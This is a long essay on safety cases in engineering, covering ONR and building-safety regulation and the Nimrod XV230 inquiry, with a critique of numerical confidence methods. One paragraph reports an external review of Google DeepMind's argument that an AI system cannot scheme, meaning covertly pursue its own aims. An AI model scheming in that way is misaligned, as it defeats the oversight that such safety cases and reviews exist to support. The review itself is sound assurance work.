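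The objection fails if it means that engineers only produce safety arguments at the end. Habli and colleagues call that a false premise, and point out that researchers at York and Adelard have long recommended developing the argument along with the system. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners, seven of whom advised starting early and updating often. Cheng and colleagues comment that the literature repeats this advice but people rarely follow it.

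Engineers sometimes have to argue for the safety of a design that already exists. Bloomfield and Rushby give the examples of systems put to a new use and components bought off the shelf. The engineers then have to find reasons for safety that are already in the design, because an argument can't create them. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, which lack the kind of structure that would supply such reasons.

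Hawkins's method is meant to address both bias and arguments written late in development. He thinks engineers already have adequate notations but need a better process. They write one level of the argument, look for serious challenges to it, and respond to each before starting the next level. They can show that the challenge is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or add evidence for a doubtful point. If the doubt is about how people will use the system, they can require evidence from its operation or set up monitoring that would reveal the problem. Independent reviewers examine the result, perhaps several times during development, and the engineers revise it when the system or its use changes.

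He illustrates this with an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The first level of the argument is that the pump is safe because the engineers have dealt with each hazard. The engineers look for challenges by asking whether the pump matches its design document, whether users could modify it, whether users will follow the guide, and whether the log is complete. They also learn from earlier pumps that some patients are allergic to the materials, so they add a fourth hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument. For the question about users, they decide to collect training records and audit reports once the pumps are in use.

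The example explains the method well but doesn't test it. Hawkins supplied the allergy himself, so the example shows what a team should do with such a discovery, but not whether the method would help them make it. Asking developers to challenge their own work also doesn't remove their bias. The pump's developers reject the worry about modifications because they know of no credible way to modify the pump and their tests show that it is tamper-proof. They may be right, but overconfident developers would write much the same thing. Hawkins leaves validation to future work, including larger examples and trials by other people.

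### Challenge from outside

Independent review is the obvious answer to a developer's bias, and the only one of these remedies that also addresses a conflict of interest. Reviewers may know of failures elsewhere that the developers haven't heard about, and can notice assumptions that everyone on the project takes for granted. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) is for independent safety assessors, who do such reviews professionally. An assessor must first understand the system and its importance for safety, then decide how rigorous to be, and only then examine the argument and evidence. Assessors should also record the argument and evidence for their own judgements, so that others can challenge those judgements.

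Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent, diligent outsiders as a good defence against bias, but observe that they are usually involved only now and then, and mostly towards the end. By then the developers have committed to a design. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes another obstacle to review, which is that authors tend to assume reviewers know as much about the system as they do.

Outside reviewers have found real faults in safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of an argument by Google DeepMind, the AI developer, that an AI system lacked the ability to scheme, meaning roughly to pursue its own aims covertly. Two reviewers each examined the logic of a different branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The review team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications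 for steps and unresolved defeaters. Such a review can't show how many flaws the reviewers missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who has finished looking for flaws still has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Several researchers have proposed calculating an answer. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian belief networks, in which an analyst assigns probabilities to the evidence and software calculates the probability of the claims that depend on it. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, which distinguishes believing that a claim is false from not knowing whether it is true. The last takes weighted averages of ratings.

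Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, and succeeded for ten. Then they altered the examples and looked for answers that no sensible engineer would accept. They kept the original weights and rules wherever they could, so that proponents could not easily blame a strange answer on misuse. They found such answers for nine of the twelve techniques. (Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all of them could give implausible results, which overstates the finding. Two of the other three papers had no example that Graydon and Holloway could repeat.)

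One of the Dempster–Shafer techniques came with an example involving two hazards, which was expanded to 21. The technique calculates how far the evidence supports the claim that the engineers have dealt with all the hazards, and how much uncertainty is left. It accepts the argument if the support is much larger than the uncertainty.

| Version of the argument | Support | Uncertainty | Accepted? |
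|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.099 | Yes |
| Evidence for one hazard is very bad | 0.765 | 0.096 | Yes |
| Reasonable evidence for all 21, but the operating history is very bad | 0.777 | 0.096 | Yes |
| Same as the second version, with 19 of the well-supported hazards listed as one | 0.079 | 0.868 | No |

In the second version, the evidence on one hazard points strongly against the engineers' claim to have eliminated it. An engineer would stop and investigate, but the good evidence about the other hazards hides the problem. Five more techniques also let good evidence mask missing or contrary evidence. The last version describes the same system with the same evidence and differs only in how somebody chose to divide up the list of hazards, yet the verdict is reversed. Graydon and Holloway found that three of the techniques were sensitive to choices of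 this kind.

Other techniques also had faults. One rates a hazard log partly on whether the person who checked it was independent and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long, well-documented record of incompetence could score highly, because the record is information on their competence. Another technique treats the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it could not distinguish two systems with the same frequencies and severities paired in opposite ways. In one system, the worst failure has a frequency of 10⁻⁹ and a severity of 10⁹, which contributes 1 to the expected harm. In the other, a failure of the same severity has a frequency of 10⁻³ and contributes a million. A third technique gave 90.0 per cent confidence in a system's safety when the analyst was 99.9 per cent sure that the list of hazards was complete, and 86.4 per cent when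 the analyst was only 0.1 per cent sure.

A strange answer in one case doesn't prove that a technique usually does worse than unaided judgement, but somebody would have to show that it does better, and the evidence was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged steps in arguments. Their judgements differed from the technique's results by roughly 0.6 to 1.1 categories on a five-point scale, about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier judgements. That is encouraging, but the experimenters had used the students' answers to set up the technique. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but they had seen only a presentation about it and no results.

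In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that no single number can express confidence. They first judge whether the argument is sound, yes or no, and calculate probabilities only if it is. This would deal with the second version in the table, because the bad evidence would fail the soundness test and nobody would calculate the probabilities. They claim that this approach avoids some of the difficulties with numerical methods, and they have built it into a prototype tool.

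The rule of multiplying confidence in independent claims can still mislead an engineer who divides up the hazards carelessly. Twenty claims at 95 per cent each multiply to about 36 per cent. If the engineer merges nineteen of them and gives the merged claim 95 per cent too, the result is about 90 per cent. The merged claim should get a much lower figure because it covers nineteen hazards, but the engineer has to notice that.

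Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests for any such method. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results, and so should people who write different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems with high scores should also have fewer accidents. This last test would be the most convincing, but it would take a long time because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their arguments confidential. The practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed preferred qualitative methods and had doubts about the numerical ones.

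### Does an explicit argument help?

All these remedies assume that it is worth making the argument explicit in the first place. Habli and colleagues list seven benefits that a 2017 review for NASA collected from proponents of assurance cases. According to them, assurance cases:

- succeed where they are suitable;
- are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
- allocate responsibility better;
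- organise information more effectively;
- cope with modern certification problems;
- offer an efficient path to certification;
- give a practical way to show due diligence.

Several of these claims are about dealing with a certifier or proving that a company was careful, so they concern the report or the regime at least as much as the argument. The claim about comprehensiveness is the closest to a claim that the reasoning itself improves.

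Habli and colleagues found very little research that tests any of this. The 2017 review relied on existing literature, which included few systematic experiments, and on what interviewees said about their own work. Habli and colleagues call accounts of successful large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". They are also concerned that time engineers spend on an argument is time they can't spend on other safety work. They support the practice, so they had little reason to exaggerate how weak the evidence is.

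Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work either, although aviation software has a good safety record. So a company that drops explicit arguments and follows a standard instead may be replacing one untested method with another.

To learn what users think, Cheng and colleagues invited 39 practitioners and six academics to be interviewed, and nine agreed. They were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American federal agency and two university researchers. They had six to 25 years of experience in fields such as cars, railways, medical devices and aviation. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers identified themes in the transcripts, a third coded them independently, and the team dropped themes with poor agreement. The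 participants then rated the importance of each theme from 1 to 5.

Participants rated two benefits highest, with an average of 3.86. (Nine whole-number ratings can't average 3.86, so some participants apparently didn't answer.) Seven said a clear structure helps developers and assessors communicate, and three said it makes a team think more rigorously about safety. One analyst described the second benefit as noticing a hidden assumption and then asking, "But do we have evidence that it is true?", as happened with the shared gauge. The biggest difficulty was navigating large arguments, followed by keeping them up to date and finding people with the skill to write them. Some participants also worried that manufacturers, who choose their own arguments, might overlook or omit things.

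The study helps identify what an experiment should examine, but it can't show that explicit arguments make anything safer. Its nine participants know the method well and agreed to discuss it, so they probably think better of it than engineers who tried it and gave up. Even so, they considered all seven difficulties at least moderately important.

Habli and colleagues propose comparing rival theories of how explicit arguments might help. In their example, some teams developing aircraft software would write a structured argument, others would keep a detailed hazard log, and others would follow the usual aviation standard. Researchers would compare how well the teams understood how software failures lead to hazards, and count safety events over five years. A more rigorous argument might help little with conventional wheel brakes, which engineers already understand, but more with software that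 taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Habli and colleagues admit that such a study would be expensive, and think detailed case studies inside companies are more realistic.

In a smaller experiment, researchers could plant known flaws, such as a shared gauge, in several arguments, give some reviewers an explicit argument and others the ordinary engineering documents, and count the flaws each group found. Since 2021, researchers seem to have put more effort into testing language models at this kind of task. *CoDefeater* (2024), a preliminary study, tested them on two assurance cases for which people had already written defeaters. The case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own beams had 103, and the case for small drones had 20. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 defeaters that a model generated for the collider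 and for a car's cruise control. Human reviewers had scored the parts of these defeaters from 0 to 2 for how specific and reasonable they were.

A model that can produce sensible objections could save reviewers a lot of time. But Habli and colleagues suggest that safety arguments may work partly because writing them by hand makes engineers understand their system better. If so, a depot that used software to generate both the objections and the answers could have a longer list of defeaters than the people at the whiteboard, even though its technician had never thought about the gauge.

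## The document: what a safety case report contains and who uses it

A safety case report sets out the safety argument in writing. If one were kept up to date and stored where the depot's technicians would look, they could learn about the shared gauge from it years later. The most detailed public guidance on these reports comes from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which in June 2026 replaced its 2022 guide, issue 7.1, with *Safety cases* (2026). ONR says the new guide cuts repetition and adds some first guidance on artificial intelligence, but otherwise doesn't fundamentally change the standards. The older guide still explains many points more fully.

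The new guide defines "safety case" both as a structured argument supported by evidence and as all the documentation that a company develops to demonstrate nuclear safety, or any part of it that the company submits. The 2022 definition covered only the documents. An inspector may now use the term for the argument, the full set of documents or a single document, but most of ONR's advice concerns the documents, which are safety case reports.

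### What goes in

ONR does not prescribe a format, but it expects certain contents. A report should describe the facility as it really is and how people operate it, including during shutdown and maintenance. It should also show that the company has searched systematically for faults, including those that start inside the plant and those caused by outside events such as earthquakes.

Companies often summarise the faults in a table called a fault schedule. In an invented schedule for a pond that stores spent reactor fuel under water, one row might begin with the failure of a cooling pump, which the company expects about once in ten years. The next entry gives the consequence if nobody acts: the water heats up, boils and eventually uncovers the fuel. The row then gives the safety function, which is to keep the fuel cool, and the measures that deliver it, a standby pump and an operator who has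 48 hours to start it. Each entry is a claim that needs support in another document. One specialist would want the standby pump's test records, and another would want evidence that the operator would notice the failure in time.

The report also has to show that the risks are ALARP. Under the 2022 guide, the company should list every option it considered, including those it rejected, justify its criteria, and show that each rejected option was either less effective or grossly disproportionate. For the pond, that might mean explaining why there is no third pump. ONR has seen companies make the decision first and attach the ALARP argument afterwards. It has also seen them claim that a design is ALARP because it meets ONR's numerical targets, but meeting a target isn't enough, as with the fuel tank's overflow limit.

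The summary or main conclusions should identify weaknesses in the design or the argument, and say what the company is doing about them.

Most companies arrange this material in tiers. The overall safety report at the top describes the facility, summarises the hazards and protections, states whether the risks are ALARP, and should make sense to somebody who reads nothing else. Below it are reports on individual facilities, then documents on design, construction and operation, and at the bottom the calculations, test results, maintenance logs and training records. The argument depends on cross-references between the main claims near the top and the evidence near the bottom.

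A reader can lose track of the argument while moving down through a report's documents. ONR's list of common problems includes reports that have all the expected parts but no "route map" to show how they fit together. It also includes reports in which an early section assumes, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart for a fire not to affect both, and later sections treat this as fact. An engineer who starts at a later section has no obvious reason to check the earlier one. Companies may also count the same safety margin twice, first to cover an uncertainty and then to make up for a different weakness. These mistakes are harder to spot when a company approves a large report one document at a time and assumes the whole is sound once every part is signed.

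### Who writes it and who owns it

The 2026 guide doesn't specify who must sign a report, but it covers ownership in detail. The duty holder remains legally responsible for the report, whoever drafts it. Within the company, authority over the report should belong to competent people, typically those directly responsible for safety. The 2022 guide is more specific, and assigns ownership of a working facility's report to its operational line managers. During design, a project team may own the report, and should then formally hand it over to the people who will run the plant. Owners have to understand the report's assumptions and limits, and know enough to judge work bought from outside specialists.

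ONR also wants operators and maintainers to help draft the safety case. Authors who don't know the plant tend to describe it as it appears in the drawings, leaving out the changes builders made on site and the wear since then.

Companies often pay consultants to do much of the work. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by an independent taskforce that the Prime Minister commissioned, reported that some duty holders and regulators outsource much of their assessment work. The taskforce thought this sustained a "consultancy ecosystem that thrives on complexity". Consultants may know more about fire modelling than anybody at the plant, so using them isn't a fault in itself. But if Wilkinson was right that people benefit mainly from preparing the report, a company that buys a finished one benefits much less.

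Under the new guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), a company should disclose where it has used AI to draft text, compile arguments or do analysis, and should check that the results are fit for their purpose. The disclosure would show an inspector where the company used AI, but not whether anybody at the plant understands the results.

### From the page to the plant

Suppose the 48 hours in the pond's fault schedule depend on the water being no warmer than 30°C when the pump fails. Somebody has to turn that condition into a limit for the operators, which the nuclear industry calls an operating rule. The control room then needs an instruction for what to do as the water approaches 30°C. The thermometer needs regular calibration, the standby pump needs regular tests, and new operators need to learn all of this. If the limit never reaches the control room, the water may sit at 40°C and the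 operators may have much less than 48 hours, even though the report hasn't changed. At the fuel depot, the assumption that nobody will raise the pumping rate would need similar treatment.

ONR calls these conditions, tests and instructions the implementable requirements, and the 2022 guide tells inspectors to look for a visible route from the report, through the working documents, to the facility. That guide listed eight qualities of a good safety case, and the 2026 guide adds a ninth, "implementable". The warning signs it lists include requirements scattered through the text and key safety measures that nobody has put into practice.

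An inspector can check part of a safety case report without following the whole argument, by taking a limit from it and asking to see that limit in the control room. This shows whether the plant matches the report, but the limit could still be wrong.

### When the plant changes

When a company modifies its plant, it should revise the affected documents along with any rules, drawings, procedures and training that depend on them. A temporary modification may need only a supplementary document that justifies it for a limited period. The company archives superseded documents as part of the formal record.

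ONR lists failure to consider the cumulative effect of small changes as a common problem. Suppose the pond's staff need 36 hours to replace a failed pump if the standby doesn't start, and the original report shows that they have 48. Over several years the company adds more fuel, fits a smaller top-up water tank and runs the pond slightly warmer, and each change cuts the available time by a fifth. If engineers compare each change with the original report, they get 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 hours every time and approve it, but the three together leave 48 × 0.8³, or about 25 hours.

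A full review at regular intervals should catch this. British nuclear operators carry out a periodic safety review, and ONR would want a robust justification for an interval of more than ten years. The review compares the plant with current standards, examines ageing, spare parts, staffing and experience elsewhere, and looks ahead at least ten years. ONR wants more than an assertion that existing arrangements are safe.

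In ONR's illustrative timetable, each ten-yearly review takes about five years. The company finishes its plan about two years before submitting the review. ONR gives its findings about nine months after submission and its decision after about a year, and the company finishes the remaining work about three years after submission. Companies may spread the work by reviewing different topics on a rolling programme, but they still have to bring the results together every ten years.

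### Two readers

According to ONR's 2022 guide, the primary purpose of a safety case is to give the duty holder the information it needs to manage the facility safely. The 2026 guide calls the duty holder the "owner and prime user" and adds that the documents should allow independent review, which may include assessment by the regulator.

These readers need different things. An operator needs to know the temperature limit and what to do if the water passes it. An assessor needs to know why the limit is 30°C and not 35°C, which software produced the figure and how it was checked. A page in the plant's own vocabulary would serve the operator, while the assessor needs the full justification in technical language. An author who worries about the assessor's questions will keep adding answers, which makes the operator's page harder to find.

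The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce thinks companies throughout the British nuclear industry overcomplicate their solutions to avoid challenge from regulators, and that the resulting documents may leave people unable to pick out the main points from the detail. ONR had already complained that much of a typical problem report read like a "technical dissertation". It distinguished technically sound reports from those that are fit for purpose, and suggested that a usability test before sign-off might help.

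The best-known figure for the length of safety cases comes from offshore oil and gas. *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports that offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and that very few of the workers they exist to protect will ever read one. Reading 600 pages at two minutes a page would take 20 hours. The report is an account of a June 2026 meeting held by the Hazards Forum, a British body for people who work on major hazards, at which about 30 senior practitioners discussed whether the Taskforce's diagnosis applied to other industries.

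The Hazards Forum gives no source for the range, and doesn't say how many reports it covers or whether it includes appendices. "Now" suggests that reports have grown, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. The range fits other accounts. Thompson and Taylor complained of 800 pages or more, and *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) found that reports on onshore petrochemical sites often run to several hundred. The range is probably about right for many offshore reports, but it is practitioners' testimony, not a survey. The Hazards Forum also mentions 44,000 pages for the planned Sizewell C nuclear power station, but those belong to its environmental impact assessment, which is a different document.

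Fear of the regulator is only one reason for the length. Sujan and colleagues attribute the several hundred pages to the need to demonstrate that risks are ALARP, which means giving reasons, including reasons for not doing things. A company that cuts those reasons from its main report has to keep them somewhere else. Sellafield, the nuclear site in Cumbria, presents its supporting justification at three levels of depth for three audiences. The Low Level Waste Repository has digital safety cases in which a change to one system updates the others, which should also make them easier to maintain. However, an assessor needs a fixed version to assess, and the Hazards Forum considers this the main remaining obstacle. It adds that companies are reluctant to revise reports anyway, because revision reopens questions they had settled with the regulator.

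The Taskforce recommended making safety cases shorter and having duty holders use them again. The UK government accepted all 47 of its recommendations in principle, and ONR presented the new guide as part of its response. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as practical documents that operators use, and faster, cheaper nuclear construction at the same standard of safety. ONR is also revising its broader assessment principles, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

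It is too early to know whether reports will get shorter, or whether shorter ones will be better. Simplification has already caused a small loss in ONR's own guidance. The condensed list of problems leaves out both the warning that meeting numerical targets doesn't make a design ALARP and the old guide's adage, "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". The legal duty hasn't changed, but an inspector who learned the job from the new list alone would miss both points.

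### Practice in six industries

The problems with length, authorship and upkeep also occur outside nuclear power. Sujan and colleagues, including Kelly, drew on a project in which specialists reviewed the literature on six British industries in early 2011. Two other experts checked each review, and the results were discussed at a workshop. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews were quick and selective. Most of the information is also now about 15 years old. The main findings about the documents and their use follow.

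| Industry | What Sujan and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Cars | Reports concentrate on the development process, and some bulky ones do little more than comply with the letter of the standard |
| Civil aviation | Authors struggle to be both clear and brief, and regulators may lack enough qualified reviewers |
| Defence | Long experience, with good reports and poor ones, including cases where staff looked after the argument and neglected the system |
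| Nuclear | Detailed guidance and a shared view of what a report should show, but the regulator still finds common faults |
| Petrochemicals | Hundreds of pages, a risk that consultants write standard reports without much input from the site, and difficulty keeping them up to date without pressure from the regulator |
| Railways | The company that controlled the track reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases, which may have made separate companies cooperate |

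The railway finding best supports having a written report. After privatisation, several companies in different buildings shared responsibility for the same trains and track. Exchanging reports gave them a reason to work out who was relying on whom, which a whiteboard would not have done.

Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. But one study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand reported that people in the industry considered safety case regulation the most effective approach, despite poor implementation.

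Car companies also disagreed about what a safety case was. Some treated it as a store for all the documents their development process produced, and others as the argument for why those documents showed that the car was safe.

### Keeping the case and the report apart

The British Ministry of Defence dealt with that ambiguity by defining two terms. The 2007 issue of its Defence Standard 00-56, since revised, defined a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe in a given use and setting. It defined a safety case report as a document that summarises the argument and evidence at a particular time. The report can therefore be fairly short and go to a decision-maker while the engineers keep working on the case. The weakness is that the decision-maker sees only the summary and has to trust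 that the full reasoning behind it exists and is sound.

The Building Safety Act 2022, passed after the Grenfell Tower fire, has a similar division for high-rise housing in England. The person or company with the main responsibility for an occupied high-rise building must prepare a safety case report. The report must contain the assessment of the risks from fire spread and structural failure, and briefly describe the steps taken to manage them. The Act defines the report, and the regulator's guidance uses "safety case" for all the information that the report summarises.

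The Building Safety Regulator examines these reports when it decides whether to issue a building assessment certificate. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures* reported that by 2 July, apparently in 2025, the regulator had finished 170 assessments and refused 125 certificates, or 74 per cent. It was then reviewing 1,454 of what the magazine called the highest-risk buildings, so other buildings might be refused less often. *What the early refusal rates tell us about safety cases*, by the consultancy Cascade Risk, gives later totals without a date or primary source: 567 decisions on 1,679 applications, with 73 per cent refused and more than half of the refusals subject to enforcement action. If those figures are right, the refusal rate hardly changed while the number of decisions more than tripled.

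Cascade Risk may be right to infer a widespread difficulty in demonstrating compliance, but the refusals don't show that owners can't write safety case reports. A certificate depends on whether those responsible for the building are meeting their duties, and the report is only one of those duties. An owner might have managed a building well and described it badly, or accurately described a building with dangerous cladding and no plan to remove it. According to Inside Housing, each refusal notice sets out the legal provisions that concerned the regulator, so the owner should know the reason. But Brocade, a company selling to building managers, reports that when it asked for the reasons behind the refusals under freedom-of-information law, the regulator replied that it did not hold that information. The published totals, which Brocade has up to 19 May 2026, therefore don't show how many refusals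 were due to poor reports and how many to poor buildings.

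## The Nimrod safety case: what the review condemned

The Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft flown by the Royal Air Force (RAF), was a bad aircraft with a bad safety case report. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to find out why. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, published on 28 October 2009 after a two-year inquiry, blames the safety case among much else. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that proper work on the safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the accident.

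### Fuel beside a hot pipe

The Nimrod was developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been in service since 1969. Pipes as hot as 400 degrees ran through the bottom of the fuselage, where leaking fuel could reach them. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added another in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

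XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft on its last flight. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that the crew received fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. They carried out the emergency drills and turned towards Kandahar, but nobody could reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet.

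Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, so part of the explanation is only probable. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. He considered a leak from a coupling less likely, and an escape caused by hot air damaging the fuel system much less likely. He rejected the coroner's different view of where the fuel came from. A competent safety argument would not have needed to settle the fuel's source, because each possibility brings fuel into contact with a hot duct.

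### Four years, three organisations

The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. In later speeches, Haddon-Cave dated the outsourcing to 2004–05, but the review's summary gives 2001 to 2005 for the whole job. The regulations that made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft were introduced in September 2002, after the work had begun.

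BAE Systems, the defence company that had inherited the Nimrod from its manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case under contract to the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team. The project team carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". A hazard could be both, so between 40 and 70 per cent were unfinished. Many of these had only a vague recommendation for further work. One of them, H73, a catastrophic fire caused by the hot ducts, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

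At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had not read the reports carefully, and had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task without enough supervision. QinetiQ sent somebody inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

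The project team then assessed how serious the remaining risks were and classed H73, the fire hazard, as "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate. The safety case had therefore identified the fatal danger, but nobody had worked out whether fuel could reach the ducts or what would happen if it did.

In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The people working on the safety case still had a chance to look at the ducts again.

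Haddon-Cave argues that those involved were so careless because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. They treated the safety case as paperwork and box-ticking because they thought they already knew the answer. This is an extreme form of the confirmation bias that worries critics of safety arguments generally.

Thirty years of flying without a catastrophic fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the fleet as a whole had run a 1 in 50 risk of such a fire every year, it would still have had about a 55 per cent chance (0.98³⁰) of going 30 years without one. The early years are also a poor guide to the later ones, because permanent air-to-air refuelling came only in about 1989, the RAF used the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s, and the fleet was ageing. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

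The project team was also distracted by cuts and reorganisation. In chapter 13 of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes years of restructuring and a target of cutting the output costs of military logistics by 20 per cent. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned about shrinking resources and growing demands, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought the pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them.

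### Twelve complaints

The review also lists twelve shortcomings in military safety cases generally, which Haddon-Cave repeated in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He described their frequency with words such as "often" and "routinely" and gave no counts, so the list is his summary of what he had seen and heard, not a survey.

He called the Ministry's own arrangements a "Safety Case regime". They were not one in the strict sense, because the review describes no outside regulator whose acceptance the Ministry needed before flying the aircraft. In the table, "arrangements" means the Ministry's rules and habits for ordering, paying for, checking and storing reports, the nearest thing it had to a regime.

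| Shortcoming | What Haddon-Cave described | Where it belongs | Disputable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Repetitive detail, often there to justify an invoice or give the report a "thud factor" | Document | Yes: payment practices encouraged it |
| Obscure language | Reports that are hard to understand | Document | Hardly |
| Wood for the trees | Minor hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones | Argument | Yes: the priorities may be right but badly presented |
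| Archaeology | For old aircraft, little more than a collection of old design and compliance papers | Document | Yes: the papers are also poor evidence about the aircraft today |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write the report | Arrangements | Yes: their ignorance weakens the argument |
| Lack of operator input | Crews and maintainers contribute little or nothing | Arrangements | Yes: the argument loses what they know |
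| Disproportionate cost | The cost bears no relation to the risk | Arrangements | Hardly |
| Ignoring age | Authors describe the aircraft as designed, without wear or deterioration | Argument | Hardly |
| Compliance only | Authors fill in a standard format because they have to, and give the answer the customer wants | Arrangements | Yes: the format is a fault in the document, and the convenient answer a fault in the argument |
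| Audits of process | Auditors check procedure and neglect substance | Arrangements | Hardly |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Authors argue that the aircraft is safe and don't ask what might make it unsafe | Argument | Hardly |
| Not living documents | Reports sit unread on shelves, or in databases that front-line staff can't easily reach | Document | Yes: the Ministry decided where to keep them |

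On these assignments, five of the complaints are about the arrangements, four about the document and three about the argument. So three-quarters concern how the Ministry obtained, wrote up and used its reports. The totals don't prove much, because seven rows are disputable. Moving all the doubtful rows in one direction could give seven complaints about the argument, or seven about the arrangements.

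The content of the rows is a better guide. None of them contains an objection to working out explicitly why an aircraft is safe, and the three about the argument are criticisms that people did too little of it. Haddon-Cave's main target was the production of reports as an end in themselves, which he called "paper safety". In the 2017 speech he recommended an article by Kelly that lists seven traps for people who write safety cases. Kelly says "the biggest bear-trap" is aiming to produce a document rather than a compelling argument. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" in the same speech, but Leveson and others have used Nimrod as evidence against them, a use that Wilkinson disputes.

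The general list is a slightly misleading guide to the accident, though, because the mistake was in the argument that H73 was tolerable. A short, clear, cheap report that reached the same conclusion would have been much easier to read but just as wrong. The faults in the document and the arrangements made the mistake harder to notice.

### Who was supposed to check

Hopkins uses Nimrod to argue that safety case regimes will almost certainly fail unless a competent regulator scrutinises the reports. He says that nobody presented the Nimrod report to an external regulator or challenged it independently, and that it was approved internally at a "customer acceptance conference".

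He seems to be right that there was no external regulator, but he makes the arrangements sound simpler than they were. He writes that the Air Force prepared the safety case, when a contractor did most of the work, and he doesn't mention the Ministry's independent adviser.

A regulator might well have caught the contractor's omissions. Apparently anybody who read BAE Systems' reports carefully could have found the hazards it had not finished assessing, and a regulator with the power to reject the safety case would have had more reason to read them carefully than a customer who wanted the job finished. BAE Systems might also have behaved differently if it had expected an expert reader.

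The project team's error would have been harder to catch, because by the end the team had labelled H73 tolerable and it was no longer an obvious gap. A regulator who checked only that every hazard had a classification would have been satisfied, though one with aircraft engineers on its staff might have asked why fuel near a 400-degree pipe was tolerable. This supports Hopkins's full position, which insists that regulators need expensive expertise, better than it supports the simple version, that somebody outside should have looked.

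QinetiQ's part is the most awkward for him. It was a separate organisation whose job was to give independent advice, and it signed without reading. Its client was the project team, so it had less independence than a regulator would. But Haddon-Cave criticises its approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant", and regulators can be lax too. He mentions Lord Cullen's inquiry into the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove, which heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the accepted safety case was adequate, so the railways had this problem even with a form of acceptance.

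Ministry of Defence (2007) guidance describes the safety case as a way of making submissions to various authorities inside the Ministry, some of which acted as internal safety regulators in specific areas. But the guidance was issued in November 2007, more than two years after the Nimrod work ended, and its example of such a regulator is naval, so it doesn't show who should have examined the Nimrod report.

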